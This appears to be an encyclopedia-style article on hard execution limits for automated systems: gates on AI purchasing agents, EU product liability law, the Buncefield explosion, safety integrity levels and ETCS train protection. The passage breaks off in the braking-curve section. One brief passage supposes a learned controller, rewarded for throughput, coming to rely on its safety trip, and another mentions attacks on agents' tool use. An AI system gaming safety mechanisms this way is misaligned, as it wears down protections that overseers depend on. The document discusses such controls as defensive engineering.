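# Hard execution limits on automated decisions in safety-critical and financial sectors

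## What a hard execution limit is and which sectors require one

A hard execution limit is a rule enforced by a mechanism outside an automated system, which stops any action that breaks the rule, regardless of the system's output. A company's payment software may classify an invoice as due, and the controller at a fuel depot may calculate that a tank has room for more petrol. Under a hard limit, neither result is enough by itself to move the money or keep the valve open. Railway engineers and chemical plant designers used the idea long before machine learning. It has drawn new attention because of AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out, often with nobody watching each step.

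Fuel depots, railways, airlines, hospitals, brokers and banks all work under hard execution limits. A mistake in these sectors can kill people or lose large sums of money, and the law usually holds someone responsible. Some limits block each action until a person approves it, while others let a machine, once licensed, act freely within fixed bounds.

### From decision to effect

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses the example of a company's AI purchasing agent, which searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. Under the company's rules, a person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000. If the agent decides to order pumps for EUR 8,000, the order is at first only text produced by the language model. The surrounding software treats the text as a request to use the purchasing tool, attaches the company's credentials and passes the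 request on. The purchasing system then creates the order, the supplier ships the pumps and sends an invoice, and the company's bank debits the account.

Koch would usually put the check at the point where the request leaves the agent's own software, because the action is by then specific enough to inspect but has not yet changed anything outside. The bank can also check later, just before it releases the funds. After that, only a refund or a lawsuit brings the money back.

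Each of these points is a gate, a place between a decision and its effect where a mechanism or a person can allow an action, refuse it, change it or refer it to someone else. Koch lists the same four outcomes (allow, deny, escalate, rewrite) and adds "log-only", which records the action without stopping it. A hard block is a refusal that the requester cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the requester can dismiss and then proceed. A gate that issues nothing stronger than a soft block does not enforce a hard execution limit.

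Refusing a payment leaves everything as it was, but petrol already flowing into a tank at the depot keeps flowing until something shuts the valve. A gate on a physical process therefore needs a safe state, which is the condition it puts the equipment in when it refuses an action or finds a fault. The safe state is a closed valve for the tank and standstill for a train, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state as simple as these.

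### Four forms of limit

The EUR 5,000 rule is an example of prior approval, in which a person or another system must approve a particular action before it takes effect. This is the most direct form of control, but it takes the most work because each action needs its own approval. It also depends on the approver having enough information and time to refuse an action.

Below EUR 5,000 the same agent works inside an operating envelope, a preset range of conditions and values within which a system may act without asking for approval. Envelopes save effort because nobody has to review ordinary cases, but limits on single actions can miss their combined effect. An agent that places two orders of EUR 4,900 with the same supplier stays within a limit on single purchases but spends nearly twice the threshold. Koch points out that an agent may look harmless at every step while the sequence as a whole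 is unacceptable. An envelope for such a system therefore has to track running totals as well as cap each action.

An independent trip is a separate device that takes its own measurement of a quantity and forces the system into a safe state when that quantity crosses a set value. The standard example is the high-level switch on a petrol tank. The trip is useful because it is independent, meaning that a fault in the deciding system does not also disable it. If the trip and the controller rely on the same gauge and the gauge sticks, both fail together. Writing a spending limit into a software agent's instructions and counting that as a control is the same mistake, because whatever misleads the agent can also mislead it about the limit.

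The last form is the kill switch, which immediately halts all further actions by a system but does not undo those already taken. Its usefulness depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. If a program sends 1,000 orders a second and the operator takes one minute to understand the problem and press the button, 60,000 orders will have gone out. A kill switch therefore works better as a backstop to the other forms than as a replacement for them.

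### Checks before the act and monitoring after it

The term "controls" often covers both prevention and monitoring, and a firm can have a lot of monitoring but little prevention. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and attaches different safeguards to the stages. Filters screen what the agent takes in. Verification compares a plan with the constraints before any of it runs. Permission gates and sandboxes (closed-off environments in which a program can do little damage) apply when the agent acts. Diagnostics check for anomalies afterwards, and tamper-evident logs run throughout.

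A safeguard can prevent an act only if it operates before or during that act. An anomaly detector that raises an alarm ten seconds after a transfer may help stop the next one, but it cannot prevent the transfer it detected. Koch cites work by Huang and colleagues, who argue that intervention before execution is often safer than filtering afterwards because some harms are irreversible.

Monitoring still has its place. Somebody has to find out that a threshold was set too high, or that a gate has been passing orders it should have refused. Koch therefore wants every control to produce evidence and to have a named owner, and sets this out as a tuple:

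κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here *a* is the person or system acting, *x* the kind of action, *r* the resource or outside effect to be protected, φ the precondition, δ the gate's decision, ε the evidence it leaves, and *o* the accountable owner. In the pump example, *a* is the purchasing agent, *x* is the creation of an order, *r* is the company's money, and φ is the condition that a person has approved anything above EUR 5,000. The decision δ is to hold the order until someone approves it, ε is an approval token with a name and a time, and *o* is the procurement department. If nobody can identify the evidence and the owner for a rule, the rule is hard to audit and to defend in court.

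### When a rule suits enforcement before the act

Many worthwhile rules work badly as hard execution limits. Koch gives four conditions for a strong candidate: the event must be observable before it happens, the rule must be determinate enough for a machine to apply, whoever depends on the system must be able to tolerate the interruption, and later review must come too late to help.

The purchasing agent has some rules that meet the conditions and one that does not. Software can check whether a supplier is on the approved list before it creates an order, the answer is yes or no, and the short delay harms nobody. The EUR 5,000 threshold meets the conditions for the same reasons. The company also wants the agent to rank suppliers in a way that is fair, explainable and open to challenge. This requirement does not meet the conditions because "fair" has no precise test that a gate could apply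 to a single order, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

A fifth requirement is that every action that changes something must be traceable and repeatable. It falls between the two because the logging must happen during the action, but the logs are used later.

Koch offers this as a method for design reviews and does not report testing it on working systems. The conditions are also not fully independent. Whether an interruption is tolerable depends on the safe state. Holding a purchase order overnight does little harm, but holding back a correction to an aircraft's controls may itself cause an accident. A gate also cannot make up for poor system design. Koch observes that filtering at run time will not usually make an agent with broad access to tools safe, and that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce when the agent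 holds only purchasing credentials.

### Who can be made to pay

Three routes to compensation recur in these sectors. The oldest is negligence, under which an operator is liable if it failed to take the care a reasonable operator would have taken and that failure caused the harm. The claimant has to prove the carelessness, so it matters a great deal whether the operator had switched off a gate or had never fitted one that the rest of the industry uses.

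Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that under strict liability, someone harmed by a product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not that anyone was careless. The maker's good intentions and thorough testing are not a defence in themselves.

The third route is regulation. A broker or bank may buy its software from a supplier and hire others to run it, but the regulator will still hold the licensed firm to its duties. The firm can then try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. The US market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, works this way. Rules on unauthorised payments also put many losses on the bank before anyone asks whose software was at fault.

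According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it a crime to omit mandatory safety safeguards or human oversight measures for high-risk AI systems where the omission endangers life or safety. It also gives people harmed by an AI system a right to obtain evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer.

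### The EU Product Liability Directive

The largest recent change to strict liability is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it on a device or uses it as a cloud service. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover e-books or bare source code. It also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a manufacturer who builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

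Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Claims cannot cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data in professional use. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

Because of these limits, a patient injured by defective dosing software can use the directive, but a firm whose trading program loses its capital cannot, and neither can a company whose agent orders pumps it did not need. If a defective product caused a fire at a depot, the neighbours could claim for damage to their houses, but the depot's owner could not claim for its tanks. In most financial cases, compensation therefore has to come through contract, negligence or the sector's own rules.

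When a court judges whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" is defective, it must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The maker of an overfill switch can therefore be liable, as can the maker of any larger product that contains the switch. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to guard against the injury in question. A manufacturer that leaves out a gate required by safety law would therefore start the case at a disadvantage, though it may rebut the presumption.

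The manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for defects caused by software or updates within its control, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. It owes the victim just as much if a hacker exploits the defect, and it cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

People harmed by a complex system often struggle to prove their case. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Germany has gone further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*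 (2026) notes that German courts will be able to order it from third parties, such as software suppliers and market surveillance authorities. A gate's logs are an obvious target for such an order, whether they help the claimant or the defendant.

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that a later correction moved by one day, and the 1985 rules still apply to older products. Progress has been slow. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's number and adoption date, which makes its higher count more credible.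 Germany published its act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

The European Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal on civil liability for AI. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended this decision in October after lawmakers had called for a revival. Claims based on fault therefore remain largely a matter for each country. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on whether software and AI systems should count as products there too. Legal 500 expects the Law Commission's final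 report in late 2027.

### What a check is worth

A firm that knows its potential liability for a mistake can calculate how much it should spend on a gate. Let *p* be the chance that an action goes wrong, *L* the loss when it does, and *c* the share of errors that a review catches. The review is worth *p* × *L* × *c* per action.

If one action in 100,000 causes a loss of $5 million, the expected loss is $50 per action. A review that catches 90% of these errors saves an average of $45 per action, so it is worth doing if it costs no more than that, including the cost of delays and of good actions wrongly stopped. If the loss is $200 instead, the expected loss is a fifth of a cent per action, and the same review saves slightly less than that. This is too little to pay for human review, but it might cover an automated check.

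The calculation also explains why firms set thresholds. Suppose a human review takes two minutes and costs EUR 2 in wages. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong orders and a wrong order loses its full value, reviewing EUR 5,000 orders breaks even when about one in 2,250 is wrong. A firm that expects its agent to make fewer errors than that could sensibly raise the threshold.

A reviewer's value depends on its catch rate, and 90% is generous for some reviewers. Koch reports that in WebGuard, a test of whether language models can foresee the results of actions on websites, the frontier models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions without specialised safeguards. In the $5 million case, a reviewer at that level would be worth less than $30 an action. Newer models may well do better. Koch also cites ToolSafe, in which guardrails on individual steps cut harmful tool use under attack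 by 65% on average and agents completed roughly 10% more of their legitimate tasks, which suggests that checks need not slow useful work.

Two complications matter more than the exact percentages. The first is that a firm weighs its own losses, which may be smaller than society's. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the $5 million, the review is worth $4.50 to the firm and $45 to society. A company with $1 million in assets cannot pay more than that whatever a court orders, so the review is worth $9 to its owners. Liability alone will leave such firms with too few gates, which is a strong argument for a regulator to require either the gate or insurance.

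Software errors also come in clusters. A program may handle 100 million actions properly and then, after a faulty update, get 1,000 wrong in a row. The average error rate is still about one in 100,000, but at $5 million each, the errors cost $5 billion all at once. A cap on how much a system may do in an hour, or a kill switch that somebody is ready to use, addresses this more directly than reviewing actions one by one.

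### The rules by sector

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The hard gate comes earlier. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.

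Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies more directly to individual decisions. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate, and these are the fields where such systems are most likely to be used.

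These duties are not yet binding. According to Mondaq, an amending regulation in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Italian decree already requires designated staff to review AI output before the police rely on it in decisions about individuals.

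In the table, "approval" can mean permission for a single act or for a whole class of machine, and the approver is sometimes a device.

| Sector | Rule | What needs approval | Who or what approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel storage (UK) | Major-accident regulations, with guidance on petrol tanks | Further filling of a tank that is nearly full | An overfill trip separate from the ordinary gauge |
| Railways (US) | Positive train control rules | Movement beyond the train's authority or above the speed limit | The dispatcher or signalling system; equipment on board brakes the train |
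| Self-driving cars (California) | Permit rules of the Department of Motor Vehicles | Driverless operation on public roads under declared conditions | The department |
| Aircraft (US) | Airworthiness certification | The design of an aircraft type, including its flight software | The Federal Aviation Administration |
| Insulin dosing (US) | Medical device rules | Dosing software and its limits, before sale | The Food and Drug Administration |
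| Prescriptions (US) | Federal prescription rules and state licensing laws | The supply of a prescription medicine | As a rule, a licensed practitioner |
| Share trading (US) | Market access rule | Each order on its way to an exchange | Automated checks under the broker's control |
| Payments through banks (EU) | Second Payment Services Directive | Most electronic payments | The payer, after the bank has verified the payer's identity |
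| Weapons (US) | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Development and fielding of certain autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials |
| Remote biometric identification (EU) | AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 | Any action based on a match | Two competent people, with exceptions |
| Police use of AI (Italy) | Decree 160/2026 | Reliance on AI output about a person; biometric identification | Designated reviewers; for biometric identification, also a judicial authority |

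## Fuel storage: the Buncefield explosion and independent safety trips

The Buncefield oil storage depot, beside the M1 motorway at Hemel Hempstead, north of London, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom in 2005. Early on Sunday 11 December that year, petrol overflowed from one of its tanks and the vapour exploded, although the tank had an independent trip meant to prevent such an overflow. The fullest account of the causes is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), published after the criminal trials were over. The Competent Authority is the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards. The main civil judgment, the High Court's *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), gives a more detailed timeline.

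### The night of the overflow

Tank 912 could hold 6,000 cubic metres. It stood on a site that Total's staff ran for Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture owned 60% by Total and 40% by Chevron. Shortly before seven on the Saturday evening, the tank began to receive petrol from a pipeline. Operators at Kingsbury, an off-site pumping station, set the flow rate. The batch was 8,400 cubic metres, but the tank had room for only 4,971 below its "high" alarm, so the supervisors in the control room would have to switch the delivery to another tank before morning.

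The supervisors followed the level on a screen fed by an automatic gauge. At about 03:05 the reading froze at just over 12 metres while the petrol kept rising. The gauge had three alarms at successive heights, but all three worked from the frozen reading, so none sounded. Neither supervisor noticed that the reading had stopped changing. The control room had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

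A separate high-level switch, set at 13.114 metres, should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm. At the rate the tank was filling, the petrol reached that height shortly before four o'clock, more than an hour before the tank overflowed, but the valves stayed open.

The two accounts differ on when the tank began to overflow and how much petrol spilled. The High Court relied on calculations that the tank was full at 05:20 and put the spill at about 300 tonnes, or roughly 400,000 litres. The Competent Authority says petrol was spilling by 05:37 and puts the spill at over 250,000 litres. The different starting times explain most of the gap. Petrol was entering the tank at about 550 cubic metres an hour until 05:53 and at about 900 after that. By 06:01, an overflow that began at 05:20 would have released about 420,000 litres, and one that began at 05:37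 about 270,000.

The falling petrol broke into droplets, evaporated and chilled the damp air into a white mist, which spread until it was about 360 metres across. At 05:50 a tanker driver reported the smell. Three minutes later the operators at Kingsbury raised the flow without telling the supervisors, which sped up the overflow by more than 60%. When a supervisor finally tried to divert the delivery, he diverted the wrong pipeline because he was mistaken about which one was feeding the tank. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

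The explosion injured 43 people and killed nobody. The fire spread to more than 20 other tanks and burned for five days. The blast destroyed the premises of 20 businesses on the neighbouring industrial estate, where about 16,500 people worked during the week.

### Why the switch did not work

A metal deck floated on the petrol in Tank 912. If it rose high enough, it lifted a weight hanging from the switch, which moved a magnet and triggered the shutdown. A technician could test the circuit without filling the tank by raising a lever on the switch, which imitated the rising deck. Returning the lever to horizontal put the switch back in service. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position useful only on tanks where the same model of switch detected low levels. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch, and a padlock should have kept the lever from dropping into it.

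Nobody fitted the padlock. Motherwell Control Systems, which installed the switch in July 2004, thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained its purpose, and the depot's staff did not know it either. After a test, the lever could be left down or fall by itself, so the switch could pass the test and be useless minutes later. According to a paper on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot's original switches from the early 1980s could not be checked at all. The newer model could be checked, but its test lever introduced a new weakness. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, even if nobody has read the instructions.

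The staff knew the tank's gauge was faulty. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell, but nobody established the cause. One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was so unreliable. The supervisors also kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full. The control screen showed a red emergency "stop" button, the nearest thing the site had to a kill switch for the pipelines run from elsewhere, but nobody had ever connected it.

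The gauge and the switch shared no sensor, so in that narrow sense they were independent. But Motherwell looked after both, and the same managers oversaw both and often did not receive reports of faults in either. The Competent Authority observed that faults in each device increased reliance on the other, and concluded that there was "no tank filling system worth its name".

### Who paid

In July 2010 a judge fined the five convicted companies a combined £5.35 million and ordered them to pay £4.08 million in costs, according to SHP Online, a safety trade publication. Total was fined £3.6 million and HOSL £1.45 million. British Pipeline Agency, which operated the neighbouring site, was fined £300,000, half for failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and half for polluting water. The fines for Total in the Competent Authority's list of charges add up to only £2.6 million.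 The £3.6 million figure is more likely to be right, because BBC News' *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield blast* also gives it, and only that figure brings the fines and costs close to the "almost £10m" in the HSE's *Buncefield response*.

TAV, which had made the failed switch, and Motherwell, which had fitted it, were each fined £1,000. TAV was dormant by then and Motherwell was in liquidation, so a large fine would have raised little money.

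The civil claims were said to exceed £750 million, about 140 times the fines. Total and HOSL admitted that one of them was vicariously liable for the supervisor on duty, or responsible for his carelessness as an employer would be, but they disagreed about which. If it was HOSL, Chevron would pay 40% of the damages.

The High Court decided the point by asking who controlled the supervisors' work. The Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009) records that HOSL had no employees and that its board met for two hours every six months. Total employed everyone on the site and issued the safety instructions, so the judge held Total liable and denied it an indemnity from HOSL or Chevron. He also faulted Total's head office for not providing an adequate system to prevent overfilling, even after a near miss in August 2003.

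English law also imposes strict liability for the escape of dangerous materials, under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Neighbouring companies inside the depot relied on this rule, and the judge rejected the defence that they had consented to the risk by being there. Total did not appeal against the finding of vicarious liability. In *Shell UK Ltd & Ors v Total UK Ltd & Ors* (2010), the Court of Appeal increased Total's liability by allowing Shell to recover losses from damage to pipelines that Shell partly owned through a trust.

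Total was therefore liable to the victims for an overflow that a working switch would have prevented, although other firms had made and fitted the switch. TAV settled Total's claim against it during the trial, and Motherwell took no part. An operator that buys a safety device cannot count on recovering the loss from the supplier, so it has a strong reason to find out how the device works.

### The safety instrumented system

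Engineers design these trips to two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and fuel depots. Their central idea is the safety instrumented system, which consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element that acts on the process. On a petrol tank, these are a level sensor, a relay or safety controller, and a shut-off valve on the inlet pipe.

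Designers keep this chain separate from the control system that handles routine filling. A common design uses compressed air to hold the valve open against a spring, so if the air or power fails, the spring closes the valve and puts the tank in its safe state.

Under IEC 61511, a company may claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system. If a fault in that system starts the accident, the company can claim nothing for that system's alarms. The three alarms on Tank 912 would therefore have earned no credit against a stuck gauge.

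The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a trip that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the trip fails to act when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
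| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A company can choose the level by working back from the accident rate it will tolerate. Suppose the ordinary controls let a tank reach its trip point once in ten years, and the company will accept an overflow once in 5,000 years. The trip must then fail no more than once in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, which requires level 2.

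A low calculated probability of failure is not enough to qualify for the level, because the calculation covers only random hardware faults, such as a corroded contact. It does not account for people misunderstanding how a switch works, so the standards also set requirements for design reviews, software, training, maintenance and the control of changes. HOSL had committed in its safety report to a formal review whenever the site replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the new switch arrived in 2004.

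### Testing, and what a test can break

Operators usually notice a broken controller because the process goes wrong, but a trip can fail unnoticed because it does nothing for years. Technicians therefore carry out proof tests, in which they exercise the trip to find hidden faults and then repair them.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that only a test reveals, and *T* the time between tests. Just after a test the device works. At a time *t* later, the chance that it has failed is about λ*t*, and by the next test the chance has grown to λ*T*. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

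probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If λ is 0.02 a year and the tests are yearly, the result is 0.01, right on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. If the owner tests only every ten years, the same device comes out at about 0.1 and barely reaches level 1. (The formula is an approximation for small values. The exact answer for ten years is 0.094.)

The formula assumes that each test leaves the device working, which was not true at Buncefield. If a technician leaves a switch disabled after one test in twenty and nobody notices until the next test, that mistake alone adds about 0.05 to the probability of failure, five times the contribution from hardware faults. Testing more often does not help, because each extra test is another chance to make the mistake. A design that cannot be left in the disabled position, like TAV's later pin, removes the problem.

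Bypasses raise a similar difficulty. A bypass deliberately switches off a trip, usually so that someone can test or repair it while the plant keeps running. Under IEC 61511, the plant may keep running with a trip bypassed only if other measures provide enough protection. For a tank, that protection might be a person who checks the level independently and can shut the inlet by hand. The site also needs a procedure for authorising and recording each bypass, with a limit on how long it may last.

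The Buncefield site had also run tanks without working switches. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 had failed, but they kept using the tank until the replacement arrived on 1 July. About 12 weeks without a working switch gives an average probability of failure of at least 0.23 for that year, too high even for level 1. Tank 911, which was busier, went without a switch for at least nine months, or 0.75 of a year.

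### Why independence matters more than duplication

An obvious way to improve a trip is to fit two sensors, either of which can close the valve. The trip then fails only if both are dead at the same time. If they fail independently, the chance of this at time *t* is about (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 between tests. With the figures used above, the average is about 0.00013, some 75 times lower than with one sensor.

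Real devices do not fail independently. The same batch of faulty parts, the same corrosive vapour or the same technician can disable both. Engineers allow for these shared causes with a factor β, the fraction of failures that strike both devices together. The result becomes:

probability of failure on demand ≈ (λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β at 0.1, the second term is 0.001 and the total is about 0.0011. The second sensor improves the trip about ninefold instead of 75-fold, and shared causes account for almost nine-tenths of the remaining failure probability.

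A third sensor of the same kind would shrink the first term almost to nothing but leave the second unchanged, so the total would fall only to about 0.0010. If the company instead kept two sensors and cut β to 0.02, by using different makes, mounting them apart and having different people maintain them, the total would fall to 0.00033, about a third of the total with three identical sensors.

The values of β are much less certain than the algebra. Shared failures are rare, so few sites have enough records to measure β, and engineers usually estimate it from checklists of good and bad practice. The checklists can miss a cause that nobody thought of. An engineer who looked only at the wiring could easily have judged the gauge and the switch on Tank 912 well separated and overlooked Motherwell's part in both. The three alarms on the gauge are the extreme case, because β was 1 for a stuck gauge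 and they gave no more protection than one alarm.

After Buncefield, the Competent Authority repeated a lesson from the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on a person responding to an alarm. It also noted that regulators, companies and trade unions had since agreed higher standards for British sites that store large volumes of petrol.

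### False stops and two-out-of-three voting

Plant managers object that trips also act when nothing is wrong. A false stop halts deliveries, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. Closing an inlet valve too fast can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline. At Buncefield, staff gave priority to the pipelines controlled from elsewhere because they feared a financial penalty for slowing or stopping them. If a trip causes enough trouble, someone will be tempted to bypass it.

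Using two sensors that can each close the valve causes more false stops, since either can raise a false alarm. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false stops, but then one dead sensor disables the trip. The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which the valve closes when any two of three sensors report a high level, so the trip still works with one dead sensor and a single false alarm doesn't trigger it.

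The table uses the same λ, yearly tests and a β of 0.1. It assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years, that technicians repair it within three days, and that a tenth of false alarms affect all the sensors at once.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.010 | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can stop the flow | 0.0011 | One in about 5 years |
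| Two sensors, both must agree | About 0.02 | One in about 100 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.0014 | One in about 100 years |

Voting protects slightly less well than the safest arrangement but causes about one-twentieth as many false stops. This answers the objection well where a false stop costs far more than two additional sensors. Voting also exposes hidden faults, because a sensor that disagrees with the other two shows that something needs repair. A second gauge on Tank 912 could have revealed the frozen reading within minutes if somebody had set up an alarm to compare the two gauges. The Joint Research Centre paper suggests that this could not be taken for granted. The existing gauging system could already compare a tank's actual movement with the intended one, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

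The probabilities of failure for the sensors, logic and valve roughly add up, so a trip with three voting sensors at 0.0014 and a single valve at 0.01 fails about once in 90 demands. Most of the money for improving such a trip should go to the valve.

### Machine learning inside and beneath a safety function

IEC 61508 was developed around hardware with measurable failure rates and software that engineers can specify and review. Its 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and it does not recommend that use at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

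ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A depot could have all three: a camera system that detects petrol vapour and shuts the inlet, an ordinary level switch that guards a tank filled by a learned controller, and a model that helps write the switch's test procedure. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no product requirements.

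Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses and apply together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series, which will contain examples of application, was still at the committee draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

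Putting a learned model inside the safety function is difficult partly because its reliability is hard to prove. Its failures depend on the input rather than occurring at a steady rate λ, and nobody may know which kinds of input cause wrong answers until they occur. Engineers can instead test the model on simulated emergencies. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 100, they need about 300 tests without a failure. For one in 1,000, the threshold of level 3, they need about 3,000. The tests must also resemble real emergencies, which is hard to establish for rare events. Retraining the model puts the earlier results in doubt.

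Voting helps much less with models than with level switches. Three copies of one model will make the same mistake on the same input, so for those mistakes β is 1. Models from different suppliers may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data.

A conventional trip around a learned controller avoids most of these problems. The switch closes the valve when the petrol reaches a set level, however the controller has been filling the tank, so engineers can calculate the trip's reliability without understanding the model. Aviation engineers use a related arrangement called run-time assurance. This approach depends on a simple measurement that separates safe from unsafe conditions, such as the level of petrol in a tank. Many of the tasks for which companies want machine learning have no such measurement.

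A learned controller can also make its trip less protective by relying on it too often. The supervisors at Buncefield used the gauge's alarms as their signal to stop filling, and a controller rewarded for throughput might learn to use the trip in the same way. With λ at 0.02 and yearly tests, a trip that is needed once in ten years allows an overflow about once in 1,000 years. If it is needed every week, almost any hidden failure will cause an overflow within days, well before the next test, so the overflow rate approaches λ, or one in 50 years. The controller therefore needs its own fill limit well below the trip point, and the operator should investigate every activation of the trip as a failure of the controls meant to act before it.

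## Trains and self-driving cars: permission for each movement or permission to operate

The trip on a petrol tank acts at one fixed level, but a train's safe speed changes with the length of clear line ahead and how well the brakes work. The European Train Control System (ETCS), the European Union's common standard for signalling and train protection, therefore recalculates the limit several times a second. It lets a train travel only as far as the point on the line permitted by its current movement authority.

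A self-driving car doesn't need permission for each movement. A public authority approves the vehicle type or the company once, and the car can then drive within set limits on roads, speeds and weather. Requiring permission for each movement, as railways do, is much stricter, but it depends on controlling everything that uses the line.

### How a train gets its movement authority

On lines where ETCS works by radio, a signaller or a scheduling program first requests a route. The interlocking, which controls the points and signals, checks that no other train is on the route or has it reserved, and locks the points in position. A trackside computer called the radio block centre then sends the train its authority, along with the speed limits and slopes ahead. The train tracks its position by measuring distance travelled and correcting the figure at transponders between the rails.

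The line is divided into blocks. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains that when a train leaves a block, the system sends the train behind it a new authority that includes that block. Simpler lines have no radio link for this, so the following train must reach a transponder to receive the new authority. If engineers put the transponder in the wrong place, drivers start braking for track that is already clear.

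If no new message arrives, the train must still stop where its existing authority ends, so losing the radio link delays trains but does not extend their permission to move. There is also an emergency stop order, which the European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) describes as an order that brakes the train with maximum force.

### The braking curve

The onboard computer has to start braking early enough for the train to stop before its authority ends. If a train travels at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a*, its stopping distance is:

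*d* = *v*²/2*a*

At 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), the train needs about 1,410 m to stop if it brakes at 0.7 m/s². A four-second delay before the brakes take hold adds about 180 m, for a total of roughly 1,590 m.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the highest speed from which the train can still stop in the distance left. With the brakes already on, that speed is 135 km/h with 1,000 m to go, 95 km/h at 500 m and 43 km/h at 100 m. These values lie on the braking curve. Allowing for the four-second delay lowers the limit at 500 m to 86 km/h.

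The figure of 0.7 m/s² is well below what the brakes normally achieve, because the computer has to assume a bad day. The European Railway Agency gives a formula for trains whose makers have stored the braking data on board:

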